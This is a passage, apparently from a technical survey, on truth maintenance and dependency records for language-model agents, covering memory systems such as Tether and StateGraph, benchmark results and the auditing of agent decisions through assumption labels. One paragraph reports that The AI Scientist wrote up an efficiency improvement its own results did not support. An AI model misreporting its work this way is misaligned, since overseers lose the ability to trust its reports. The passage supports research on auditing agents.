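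Many machines lack the exact description that circuits and programs come with. One task in the 2025 competition was to diagnose the air intake of a real car engine from noisy sensor readings and a partial mathematical model. *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, which used neural networks to learn how the engine normally behaves. The partial model determined which measurements the program should compare to tell the four possible faults apart.

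| | Data supplied to the entrants | New driving cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 87% | 100% |
| False alarms | 0% | many |
| Average probability given to the correct fault | 73.8% | 66.2% |

The perfect detection rate on the new cycle overstates how well the program performed, since a program that raises many alarms will also catch the real faults. The false alarms arose because the network had learned normal behaviour from only two drives and classified unfamiliar driving as a fault. This is the same kind of error as blaming M1 for a wiring mistake, except that here the model was wrong about the whole engine. The program still identified the correct fault much more often than the 25 per cent expected from guessing evenly among four.

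Such scores depend heavily on what counts as a correct answer. *Assessing Diagnosis Algorithms* (Pill and de Kleer, 2025) describes two inverters in a row that both fail by passing their input through unchanged. The final output is still correct for every input, so no test at the ends can reveal the faults, and a program that reports nothing wrong has reasoned correctly. In other cases, several faults produce identical readings, so it is unfair to penalize a program for naming the wrong one. Earlier competitions didn't allow for this in their scoring, which lowered the results.

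Pill and de Kleer therefore prefer to judge a program by the cost of repairs based on its output. Suppose exactly one of three components is faulty, the program assigns them fault probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each costs the same to replace. If the probabilities are right, a mechanic who replaces the components in that order until the machine works needs on average 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5 replacements.

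## Dependency records for language-model agents

GDE can trace a wrong output to a faulty part because an engineer has described the circuit in advance, but nobody supplies such a description for a language-model agent. The agent reads documents, draws conclusions from them and acts. When one of the documents proves wrong, the simplest way to work out which conclusions still hold is to ask the language model.

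### What models do without a record

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this arrangement on ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest of the four tasks, a model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority. The model answers B. The experimenters then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask the model again, with the earlier conversation still in its context. The answer should still be B, because B has the highest score. In other cases a different candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

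The models' first answers were all correct. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1 per cent of cases where the answer should change, but only 46.7 per cent of cases where it should stay the same.

The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model could get every case where the answer should change right by striking out the candidate who has lost priority and choosing the best of the others. That method would fail whenever the answer should stay the same. Qwen3-14B came close to this pattern, scoring 100 per cent when the answer should change and 17.1 per cent when it should stay. Llama-3.1-8B kept the right answer in 91.1 per cent of cases, so individual models differed greatly from the average. Size doesn't explain these differences, since the smaller Qwen3-4B did better than Qwen3-14B.

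The other tasks were bAbI, which requires a model to keep track of a changing situation, and two tests of logical inference, FOLIO and ProofWriter. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the ten models:

| Task | First answer | Should stay: direct | Should stay: with reasoning | Should change: direct | Should change: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
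| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

In the logical tests, the models were often wrong before anyone withdrew anything, so the low scores there have more than one cause. Direct answers on bAbI were worse when the answer should have changed.

Reasoning aloud before answering helped on every task, but some models made the same mistake in their reasoning. After a candidate called S lost priority, they chose between the other two without considering S. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points in the cases where the answer should stay the same, compared with 1.4 for a general request to be accurate.

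Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, worked much better. Park and colleagues fine-tuned five of the models on choosing a candidate, and all five then kept the right answer at least 98.8 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on each of the other tasks raised accuracy on that task by 31.5 to 53.2 points. But models trained only on choosing a candidate gained just 2 to 6 points on the other tasks. They may have learned what the answers to one kind of question look like rather than how to search for surviving support.

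Small models can also fail in the opposite way. Abouzahra (2026), in *NAQD Env*, gave three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters a list of planned actions and the conditions each one requires. Some actions have alternative conditions and remain permitted while any one of these holds. Events then arrive, such as a corrected document or a revoked permission, and the model chooses one of eight responses for each action, such as proceeding, withdrawing the action or asking for verification. The models withdrew at most 6 per cent of the actions that an event had newly blocked. In one test they never withdrew an action that still had alternative support, but a model that rarely withdraws anything would pass that test anyway.

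Task format may explain why these models gave up too little and Park's gave up too much. In Park's experiment, the withdrawal comes just before a question with a one-letter answer. In NAQD-Env, it is one entry in a long structured prompt. Abouzahra notes that the prompt's length and the strict answer format may have caused some of the errors.

A follow-up paper, *Learning When to Withdraw* (Abouzahra, 2026), shows that the choice of training examples matters. Fine-tuned versions of the smallest model correctly withdrew between 46 and 86 per cent of the blocked actions. The version whose examples contained no alternative conditions also withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had support, as if it had learned that a failed condition always blocks the action. Three versions trained with such conditions in their examples wrongly withdrew one action or none. Abouzahra trained each version only once,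 and the sets of examples also differed in other ways.

None of these experiments included a frontier model, so they don't show how well the strongest agents recognise surviving support. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a related problem. A user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day. Months later, the user mentions having broken a leg. Nobody tells the assistant that the earlier statement no longer holds. STALE then tests the assistant in three ways:

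- It asks directly whether the user still cycles to work.
- It asks for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", to see whether the assistant accepts the outdated premise.
- It asks for a plan for this week's commute, without mentioning the bicycle or the leg.

Across 400 such scenarios, the best model answered 55.2 per cent of the questions correctly. These results date from May 2026, and models have improved since then. Chao and colleagues found that models often retrieved the new information but did not act on it.

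A TMS alone would not solve this problem, because it follows only recorded links. In this example, nobody has recorded that cycling to work depends on having two healthy legs.

Even an older model can follow dependency links when they are explicit. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o by giving it a chain of reasoning and asking which steps would lose their support if one premise failed. GPT-4o answered correctly in all 64 cases when it received only the relevant chain, about 550 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and in 61 when it had to find the chain in about 51,000 tokens. In these cases, every step that depended on the premise lost its support, so GPT-4o did not have to recognise alternative support. The result suggests that a dependency record could help a capable model mainly by showing it the relevant links.

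### Tether: storing the reasons with the result

An agent with a long history cannot reread all of it before each action. A memory system retrieves a few records that seem relevant, so the agent may see a conclusion without the newer information that undermines it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Tether, a memory system designed for this situation.

The agent publishes software, datasets and similar objects, and may publish only those that pass verification. Each check uses resources, so the agent should reuse earlier results where it can. In one simulated history, a user pastes in a list of components showing that the library grouse v2 uses the model aspen v3, which depends on the signing key onyx v4. The agent checks all three, and they pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Six sessions after that,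 the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2. The agent retrieves the record that grouse v2 passed, but nothing about the key. An agent with an ordinary memory publishes the library, although every record in its memory was true when written.

Tether works as follows:

1. After each session, a language model reads the transcript and about ten earlier records. For every object that the agent checked, it stores the exact version and the result.
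2. With each result, it stores the versions on which the result depends. The record for grouse v2 thus names aspen v3.
3. When the agent next consults its memory, an ordinary program searches the whole store for versions in doubt. These are versions that have no passing result on record or that have a newer version.
4. If a passing result depends on a version in doubt, directly or through other records, the program shows the agent the result as unsettled.
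5. The agent can then check the object again.

Step 2 happens when the reasons are easy to see, because the user has just pasted them in or the memory has just retrieved them. By the time the key fails, the agent may have no reason to think of grouse v2.

Tether recomputes each result's state on every read instead of storing withdrawals, so an old result counts as passing again if everything it depends on recovers. Like a system that stores only justifications, it has no labels that could grow too long. When Wang and colleagues stored the withdrawn results, the agent made more mistakes, because the model that wrote later records treated the stored values as facts from the conversation.

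To test Tether, Wang and colleagues built FALLOUT, a generator of long simulated histories in which one object fails and others depend on it. The main test had 60 histories and 2,903 objects that a user asked the agent to publish. Of these, 1,364 failed because of something they depended on. The agent and the memory writer both used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. The ordinary memory in the table is Tether without the stored dependencies, and Mem0, Graphiti and A-Mem are existing memory systems:

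| Memory | Downstream failures published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None: check everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Ordinary memory | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| Graphiti | 9% | 0.83 |
| A-Mem | 9% | 0.86 |
| Ordinary memory, with all results withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

With Tether, the agent published 4 of the 1,364 objects and made 37 per cent fewer checks than an agent that verified everything, because it skipped checks on objects that no failure had affected. A much cruder rule, withdrawing every result after any failure, was just as safe downstream but required 32 per cent more checks than Tether. The main benefit of tracking dependencies was therefore fewer checks.

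The ordinary memory failed mostly because the retrieved records lacked the relevant information. Wang and colleagues looked at cases where this memory still showed a result as passing and the agent decided without a check. The agent published 645 of 657 objects when the retrieved records contained nothing about the failed component, and 199 of 318 when they contained something about it. Retrieving that information was therefore often not enough to stop the agent from publishing.

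Tether works well only if the memory writer captures the dependencies. In a variant of the test, the user sometimes described the components in a different session from the one in which the agent checked them:

| When the user described the components | Dependencies captured | Downstream failures published |
|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the check | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84% | 9.4% |
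| In a later session | 66% | 22.1% |

The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects whose dependency records were complete, but 40 of 81 whose records were missing a link. With Graphiti and A-Mem, the rate stayed at 2 to 3 per cent in this variant because the agent checked nearly everything. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent should still verify everything if the record may be incomplete and a single bad publication would be unacceptable.

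The writer can also miss the failure itself. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller open-weight model, was both writer and agent, the share of downstream failures published rose to 30 per cent. About half of these publications involved a missing dependency, and the rest a failure that the writer had never recorded. Even gpt-6-luna had trouble with real security advisories for Go libraries. If an advisory gave a range of affected versions and a user mentioned it only incidentally, the writer left most of those versions marked as passing. The agent then published about two thirds of the affected versions, with or without Tether's dependencies.

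### Grounded Continuation: following a whole conversation

Tether records dependencies only for the results of checks. He and colleagues try to record them for everything that people and models assert in a conversation. They use a language model, called the Interpreter, to translate each utterance into one or more of eight operations. Here they are with examples from an imaginary discussion of a website failure:

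| Operation | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Adds an observation | The payment page has been down since noon |
| Hypothesize | Proposes an explanation | Perhaps its security certificate has expired |
| Support | Strengthens a hypothesis | The certificate was due to expire at noon |
| Undermine | Weakens a hypothesis | The login page uses the same certificate and still works |
| Revise | Corrects an earlier claim | The page went down at eleven, not at noon |
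| Expand awareness | Introduces something new to consider | There is also a backup server |
| Question | Records an open question | Why did traffic triple this morning? |
| Resolve | Settles a matter | We have confirmed that the backup server caused it |

An ordinary program uses these operations to build a dependency map. The map lists the earlier records that support each claim and marks the claim as active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. Active and resolved claims are in good standing.

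Suppose the agent is about to say that the team should renew the certificate. The program finds the record for this claim and follows its links back through everything that supports it. The statement is grounded only if all of these records are valid. The program flags the statement if someone has already ruled out the certificate as the cause, or if the claim has no record. It can also follow the links forward to list everything that depends on a withdrawn premise.

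He and colleagues prove that the program finds exactly the recorded dependents, in time proportional to the size of the map. As with de Kleer's labels, the proof takes the recorded links as given, so it can't show that the Interpreter interpreted the conversation correctly.

Two benchmarks let He and colleagues test the map without the Interpreter, because they supply every change in structured form. ReviseQA asks a model to reassess a conclusion after each of seven changes to the facts. MemAB-FC presents a long stream of numbered facts, many of which later facts replace, and asks for current values. Some questions need one fact, and others need a chain of several. The table compares the map with a model that reads all the text and with retrieval, which gives the model the passages that best match the question. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except that a ReviseQA scenario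 counts as correct only if the model answers correctly after all seven changes:

| Test and model | All the text | Retrieval | Dependency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 | 14.9 | 20.2 |
| ReviseQA, GPT-4o | 16.1 | 24.2 | 34.8 |
| MemAB-FC, one fact, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 46.3 | 97.5 |
| MemAB-FC, one fact, GPT-4o | 40.0 | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| MemAB-FC, chain of facts, Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5 | 4.0 | 64.2 |
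| MemAB-FC, chain of facts, GPT-4o | 6.0 | 13.0 | 73.8 |

On MemAB-FC, GPT-4o read all the text only for the shortest stream. The map helped most with chains of facts. Retrieval may return an outdated fact alongside its replacement, and choosing the wrong one makes the rest of the chain wrong.

He and colleagues then had GPT-4o act as the Interpreter and build the map from raw text. On ReviseQA, this shifted accuracy after two or seven changes by less than 2.3 percentage points for every model. On the two shorter MemAB-FC streams, with three of the models, it shifted accuracy by at most 1.5 points. The Interpreter recorded the removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 cases where an edit to a ReviseQA scenario removed a premise behind the conclusion.

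These texts are tidier than most conversations. The gain was smaller on BEAM, a set of long open-ended conversations with no structured input available. When someone had later revised part of the evidence, answers scored 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with retrieval. When all the evidence was still valid, the scores were about equal, at 0.347 with the map and 0.353 with retrieval.

The Interpreter also classified operations less accurately in a scripted conversation among engineers. Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall, but at the four turns where a claim's status changed or a new possibility came up, it identified exactly the right operations only 30 per cent of the time. Errors at these turns are especially important because they can make the program keep or withdraw the wrong conclusions.

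### PACMI and StateGraph: supplied and inferred links

Yiqi Wang, who led the work on Tether, also led the work on two other systems. In *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's builders supply the dependencies. A language model decides which memory new evidence replaces, and a program follows those dependencies from that memory. The program doesn't delete anything, so the agent can still answer questions about the past. When a language model instead rewrote the memory after each change, the agent answered only 42 per cent of such questions correctly.

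PACMI answered 99 per cent of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90 per cent for the best alternative, but the dependency links account for little of this result. When Wang, Liu and colleagues stopped PACMI from following the links, its errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. When they removed a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question, errors on the 100 questions with such assumptions rose from 3 to 50. Each case had only six earlier memories, and the model received up to five entries at once, so it usually had the relevant evidence even without the links.

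StateGraph, described in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has to find the dependencies itself. It looks for pairs of statements that may be linked, such as those that concern the same task or that someone joined with "because". It then uses a language model to check whether the second statement would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. If it wouldn't, the link is strict. If the first statement gives some support but the second could hold without it, the link is weak. If the two merely share a subject, StateGraph discards the link.

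This test helps distinguish dependence from similarity. A meeting's agenda and time concern the same meeting, but the agenda can stay the same if the time changes. A flight's description may share no words with the meeting's, yet the flight can make the meeting impossible.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested StateGraph on 50 cases they had written themselves. It scored 79.5 out of 100 for finding the statements that a change had indirectly invalidated, while the best existing system scored 64.3. Missed statements and false alarms both lower the score. But StateGraph's first step found only 62.5 per cent of the true dependencies. Because the same language model proposes the links, tests them and looks for other support, a misunderstanding at one step may go unnoticed at the next.

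### When one of two reasons fails

These systems differ in how they handle a conclusion supported by two independent reasons. Suppose a purchasing agent concludes that a supplier is certified because it has a copy of the supplier's certificate and because the regulator's register lists the supplier. It therefore concludes that it may place an order. It also plans to attach the certificate to the purchase file. Then the certificate turns out to belong to another company with a similar name.

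Let C be the assumption that the certificate belongs to this supplier, and G the assumption that the register is correct. An ATMS would have these labels:

| | Before | After C fails |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is certified | {C}, {G} | {G} |
| The agent may place the order | {C}, {G} | {G} |
| The agent can attach the certificate | {C} | none |

The agent should drop the attachment and go ahead with the order. NAQD-Env's rules require the same choice. In Abouzahra's illustration, one action needs a particular piece of evidence, and another can use either that evidence or an independent substitute. PIEQ, which checks proposed repairs to computer infrastructure, could also keep both supports.

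The other systems would treat the order as follows:

| System | Source of the dependencies | Can the order go ahead after C fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | The model that writes the memory | Only after another check |
| PACMI | The benchmark's annotators | No, or only after verification |
| Grounded Continuation | Structured input or the Interpreter | It depends on how the conversation entered the map |
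| StateGraph | A language model that proposes and tests links | Yes |

Tether keeps one list of dependencies for each result, and every item on it must pass. If the list for "the supplier is certified" contains both the certificate and the register, Tether withdraws the conclusion when either fails. It can't store a second result with a different list, because it keeps only one result for each version of an object. Requiring every item to pass suits the software in FALLOUT, where a library needs all its components. It also does limited harm when the agent can repeat the check, since the agent confirms the certification and proceeds. If no check is available, as with many historical or personal facts, the agent loses a conclusion that good evidence still supports.

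PACMI has a similar limitation. If several paths lead to the same memory, the program keeps the most severe status that any of them gives it. PACMI therefore marks the certification as needing verification because the certificate failed, whatever the register contains. If the permission to order depended on that conclusion, PACMI keeps the permission mainly as a historical record. The benchmark never tests this rule for combining paths because each case has a single chain.

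In Grounded Continuation, a record becomes ungrounded when any of its ancestors fails, but the same claim can have several records. If someone cites both the certificate and the register to say that the supplier is certified, the map contains one record with two supports, and that record becomes ungrounded if the certificate fails. If one person cites the certificate and another later cites the register, the map contains two records, and the second stays grounded. The permission to order still becomes ungrounded if it rests on the first record, even though the second makes the same claim. An ATMS avoids this by using one node for each statement, however many justifications the statement has.

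StateGraph looks for other support before it withdraws a conclusion. The support must be current, sufficient and non-circular, and it must not depend on the failed statement. The register meets these conditions, so the certification and the order stand. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues removed the search for other support, the score on the 50 cases fell from 79.5 to 68.2, and the rate of wrongly withdrawn statements rose from 5.2 to 21.0 per cent.

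But StateGraph can go wrong when the second reason fails too. Suppose the agent had both documents when StateGraph tested the links. The certification would have survived the loss of either one, so both links are weak. If the certificate fails and then the register does, the certification has no support left. But when a weak link fails, StateGraph's rules only mark the conclusion it supports as uncertain and don't update anything that depends on that conclusion. The permission to order, which depends entirely on the certification, therefore remains current unless StateGraph detects the uncertain premise when the agent tries to use the permission.

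The result also depends on the sequence of events. If the agent had only the certificate when StateGraph tested its link, that link is strict, while the register's link, tested later, is weak. When both fail, the withdrawal reaches the order if the register fails first, but not if the certificate does. In an ATMS, the order's label ends up empty either way.

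## What an assumption label would tell an auditor

If an agent correctly reports every step of its reasoning to an ATMS, the ATMS can compute a label for each of the agent's decisions. An auditor may already have a log of what the agent did, and perhaps a graph of which results came from which sources. The label is worth computing only if the auditor can use it to answer questions that can't be answered from these simpler records.

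### Logs, provenance graphs and labels

A log records events in order. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a strict kind of log in which a supervising program adds one entry whenever it accepts or rejects another agent's proposal, and nobody can remove an entry.

Even with a complete log, an auditor may still have to work out which results a claim rests on. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) discusses an evaluation of The AI Scientist, a program that designs experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. In one project, the program tried to make neural network training more efficient. Its method was more accurate but needed 23 per cent more computation, and its paper still reported an improvement in efficiency. The evaluators spent hours reading code and logs to work out what the program had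 optimised for, because nothing in the logs connected the claim to the results behind it.

A provenance graph makes such connections explicit by recording what came from what. PROV, a common standard for these graphs, links documents and results to the activities that used or produced them, and to the people or programs responsible. An auditor can follow these links backwards or forwards, as with the justifications in a TMS.

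A label shows which sets of assumptions are enough for the conclusion. Similarly, in database research, the minimal witness basis of a query result lists each minimal set of records that would produce the result on its own. The lineage of the result contains all the records that contributed to it. *Default-all is dangerous!* (2011) explains that merging all the witness sets gives the lineage. The lineage therefore doesn't show which records belonged together.

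### A release with two lines of support

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to release version 12 of a payment program to all customers. It has two lines of evidence that the release is safe, and considers either one sufficient:

- Tests cover the change (T), and staging, the copy of the system used for testing, matches production, the live system (S).
- A trial release to a few customers went well (C), and the monitoring that reported this is reliable (M).

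The three records would contain the following:

| Record | What it contains about the release |
|---|---|
| Log | 9:00, tests pass; 9:20, agent compares staging with production; 9:30, trial begins; 11:30, monitoring reports no errors; 11:40, agent releases version 12 |
| Provenance graph | The judgement came from the test report, the comparison, the trial and the monitoring data |
| Label | {T, S}, {C, M} |

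No single failed assumption removes the support. If the tests missed the change, the release still has the support of {C, M}. Support disappears only when at least one assumption in each environment fails, so the minimal sets of failures that remove it are {T, C}, {T, M}, {S, C} and {S, M}. These are the minimal hitting sets of the label, just as GDE's diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of its conflicts. T and S can fail together without removing the support, and so can C and M.

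A program with only a flat list of four dependencies would raise an alarm whenever any of them failed. There are 15 ways for at least one assumption to fail, and only 9 of them remove the support, so the other 6 produce false alarms. Those 6 are also the most likely cases if failures are rare. If each assumption independently has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance of an alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 per cent, but the chance of losing both lines of support is (1 − 0.95²)², or just under 1 per cent. About nineteen alarms in twenty would be false.

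The flat list would be right if the agent needed all four assumptions together, with the label {T, S, C, M}. But 114 different labels use exactly these four assumptions and produce the same list, so an auditor can't tell from the list which label is correct.

A list can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the monitoring and the comparison of staging with production both rely on one configuration server, and let K be the assumption that its data are correct. The label becomes {T, S, K}, {C, M, K}. K is in both sets, so the conclusion loses all support if K alone fails, but the list shows K only as a fifth item.

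Friedman, Rye and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis*, built a program that finds such weaknesses for intelligence analysts. It takes a PROV graph, treats each activity as a justification, and computes the environments of every conclusion. In a fictional exercise, three lines of evidence place a cargo ship, the Lady Ada, in the United States: the ship's own transponder, a news report and a social media post. If the analyst switches off everything that ships report about themselves, the news report and the post still support the conclusion. If she also switches off the software that recognises names in text, the conclusion has no support left, because both texts passed through that software. Friedman and colleagues have not tested whether the program helps analysts reach better judgements.

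Their method works because the graph has a separate activity for each way of reaching the conclusion. If the release agent had considered all its evidence in one step, the graph would show one activity with four inputs, and no program could recover the two alternatives from it.

Someone also has to decide how much evidence is enough. A cautious operator might allow a release only when the tests and the trial agree, which would make {T, S, C, M} the right label. Another might accept either line of evidence but want a warning when one fails, because the release then depends on the other alone. PIEQ, the system that checks repairs to computer infrastructure, meets a similar need by counting derivations that share no observations.

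### Comparing decisions

With labels for many decisions instead of one, the auditor can also find which assumption the most decisions share and which pairs of decisions rest on incompatible assumptions. Suppose the same agent makes four more decisions. N is the assumption that staging no longer matches production, so {S, N} is a nogood.

| Decision | Label |
|---|---|
| Release version 12 to everyone | {T, S}, {C, M} |
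| Delete version 11 | {C, M} |
| End the engineers' night watch | {M} |
| Copy staging's settings to the backup site | {S} |
| Rebuild staging | {N} |

To estimate the damage from a failed assumption, the auditor should count only the decisions in which that assumption belongs to every environment. M, the monitoring assumption, appears in three labels, more than any other assumption, but only deleting version 11 and ending the night watch need it. The release would still have {T, S} if M failed.

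A program can find incompatible decisions by joining each environment of one decision with each environment of the other. If every union contains a nogood, no consistent set of assumptions supports both decisions. Copying staging's settings and rebuilding staging are incompatible because their only union, {S, N}, is a nogood. The agent treated staging as a faithful copy of production in one decision and as a faulty copy in the other.

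The release and the rebuilding of staging are compatible. One union, {T, S, N}, contains the nogood, but {C, M, N} does not, because the trial supports the release without any assumption about staging. An auditor with flat lists would see S listed for the release and N for the rebuilding, and might report a contradiction. An ATMS does not compare the two labels by itself, since de Kleer designed it to keep contradictory contexts side by side.

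If the labels are too long to store, the auditor can still answer some of these questions from the justifications. A program can check whether a decision needs assumption M by applying the justifications forwards from the agent's other assumptions and testing whether the decision still follows. With 40 assumptions, 40 such runs find every assumption whose failure alone would remove the decision's support, and 780 more test every pair.

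### What a decision rested on then and now

Withdrawing a belief does not undo an action based on it. If C fails, the conclusion that version 11 was safe to delete loses its support, but version 11 is still gone. In an ATMS, "the agent deleted version 11" would be a premise with the label {{}}, while "it is safe to delete version 11" would have the label {{C, M}}.

The auditor needs the label a decision had when the agent made it, which shows the assumptions it rested on then, to judge whether the agent acted reasonably. She also needs the decision's current label to decide whether anyone has to repair the consequences.

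Suppose the agent takes all five decisions on Monday. On Wednesday an engineer discovers that the tests never covered the change, so T was already false on Monday. On Friday the monitoring system breaks down. The labels of two conclusions are then:

| Conclusion | On Monday, from Monday's records | On Monday, from Friday's records | On Friday, from Friday's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release of version 12 was safe | {T, S}, {C, M} | {C, M} | {C, M} |
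| The night watch is unnecessary | {M} | {M} | none |

The release still rests on {C, M} on Friday because the monitoring worked during the trial. Ending the night watch requires monitoring that works every night, so that decision was reasonable on Monday but needs reversing on Friday. M therefore has to be split into two dated assumptions, one about Monday's trial and one about tonight. With a single undated M, the program could only keep M's support for both conclusions or withdraw it from both.

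Databases handle this with two dates. Valid time is when a statement was true, and transaction time is when the system recorded it. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, uses them to separate an update, where the world changed, from a revision, where the record had been wrong. The monitoring breakdown is an update, and the discovery about the tests is a revision. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) points out that with only one date, both look the same, because in each case the agent believed something earlier and now believes the opposite. In an example from *Time and Space* (2026), "Did I know about the trip before I paid for it?" is a question about transaction time, while whether the trip was still planned on 27 January is a question about valid time.

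Rules need dates as well. *Quipu* (Brown, 2026) presents a database that checks what agents write against a set of rules and stores each verdict. In a scripted test without language models, the rules changed partway through. Brown recomputed 50 favourable verdicts under the rules in force at the time and got the same result for all 50, whereas the latest rules would have given the wrong result for every one.

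In an ATMS, the justifications serve as the rules, so the auditor needs Monday's justifications to recover Monday's label. De Kleer's program keeps only the current label and deletes environments as nogoods arrive. A version for auditors could store a date with every assumption, justification and nogood, then recompute the label for any day.

Even with the right dates, the consequences can be hard to repair. According to Zhang, attempts to undo an agent's actions fail mostly because it is difficult to identify which earlier state to restore.

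### What current audit proposals record

Few researchers have worked on this kind of audit. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, counts 88 works on reconstructing which records justified an action and calls this research shallow.

Current guidance concentrates on logs. Researchers, AI developers and government safety institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 to discuss how to manage the risks of agents, and their work led to ten principles. One of these, auditability, requires that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. Organisations that deploy agents should protect these logs against tampering. However, Ghanem and Al-Bander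 (2026) note in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that proving a record is unaltered does not show how much it covers.

An auditor with such a log could see what the agent considered at the time. She still might not be able to tell whether the release has enough support without T, because the principle does not require developers to separate joint reasons from alternative ones.

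*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, proposes a test for such records. Auditors would try to reproduce a sample of past trades from the records alone, without the agent's explanation. A successful replay shows that the recorded inputs were enough for the trade. To find out which inputs were unnecessary, the auditor would have to replay the decision with some of them removed.

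*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and copies its transcript. A language model then groups the entries into steps and adds links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". Kim and colleagues demonstrated the program on two sessions with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In one, the agent extended a software library with a function that finds paths through a network, and reported one passing test run. The graph showed that the agent had tested the main behaviour, then added code for requests that name a point missing from the network and tested that separately, so a reviewer could see what each of the two tests covered. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers found more mistakes with the graph. For the release of version 12, the graph would show four "supports" links but not which combinations of them are sufficient.

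*AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a provenance graph from an ordinary log after the agent has finished. The program links a tool call to an earlier result if both mention the same file, identifier or web address, and a language model suggests corrections to the less certain links. In one demonstration, an agent calculated a frequency of the hydrogen atom. The graph showed that several physical constants were used to calculate one intermediate value, which was then used in two later calculations. This graph shows almost as much as an assumption label would, because a formula needs all its inputs. A graph may show less than a label when the conclusion is a judgement that a release is safe, because such a judgement may not need all its inputs.

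AgentTrails also merges similar steps from several runs, so an auditor can see which data and tools many runs share. That helps her look for common assumptions, although two agents can read the same file without both assuming that it is up to date. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct links in ten logs by hand, but have only preliminary results so far on how many the program finds.

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures for agents that write research reports:

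- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims with a complete path back to their sources.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of citations in which the source really implies the claim.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent discloses.
- **Audit effort** is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

They illustrate the measures with one constructed example and report no experiment. In their graph, the path of a claim includes everything upstream of it, so reasons that are needed together look the same as reasons that would each be enough alone. This distorts their quick estimate of audit effort, which counts the steps and sources on the path. Adding the trial to the tests would make the release look harder to audit, although an auditor would need to confirm only one of the two. They count conflicts only between pairs of sources,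 so the measure would miss three sources that contradict one another only when taken together.

In *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, Moghaddam (2026) has a language model draft an argument for a decision, such as whether someone is eligible for a public benefit. An ordinary program accepts the draft only if every claim has evidence or is marked as an assumption that a person must approve. It also rejects direct conflicts between claims unless the graph represents them explicitly. Inference steps have their own nodes, so the tests and the trial could enter the graph as separate arguments for the same claim, and an ATMS could compute a label from them. But a claim can pass with one piece of evidence, so the program might accept the test report even if the agent never mentioned staging. Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples and guarantees that follow from its rules,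 but does not test it empirically.

The proposals would help with the auditor's questions as follows:

| Proposal | What did the decision rest on then? | What does it rest on now? | Which assumption do most decisions share? | Which decisions are incompatible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Lists the supporting evidence | Shows what a failure may affect | Only within a session | No |
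| Rasheed and colleagues | Lists the supporting sources | Shows what a failure may affect | Shows shared sources within a report | Only conflicts between a report's sources |
| Wu and colleagues | Lists the data used | Shows what a failure may affect | Shows shared data and steps | No |
| Moghaddam | Lists evidence and stated assumptions | Shows what a failure may affect | Possible if cases use the same names for assumptions | Only direct conflicts within a case |
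| Friedman and colleagues | Gives the sufficient sets | Yes, after the analyst switches off what failed | Shows shared sources within a graph | No |

*AutoResearch* (2026), a framework for automating research, also stores the sets of evidence that suffice for each claim, and it equates them with an ATMS label. If someone rejects a piece of evidence, the program can check whether another set still supports the claim. However, it has no nogoods, and when evidence contradicts a claim, it only marks the claim as contested. An auditor could use such a record to confirm that the release has enough support without T, but not to discover that the agent relied on one assumption when it copied staging's settings and on the opposite assumption when it rebuilt staging.

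## Whether an agent's recorded dependencies can be trusted

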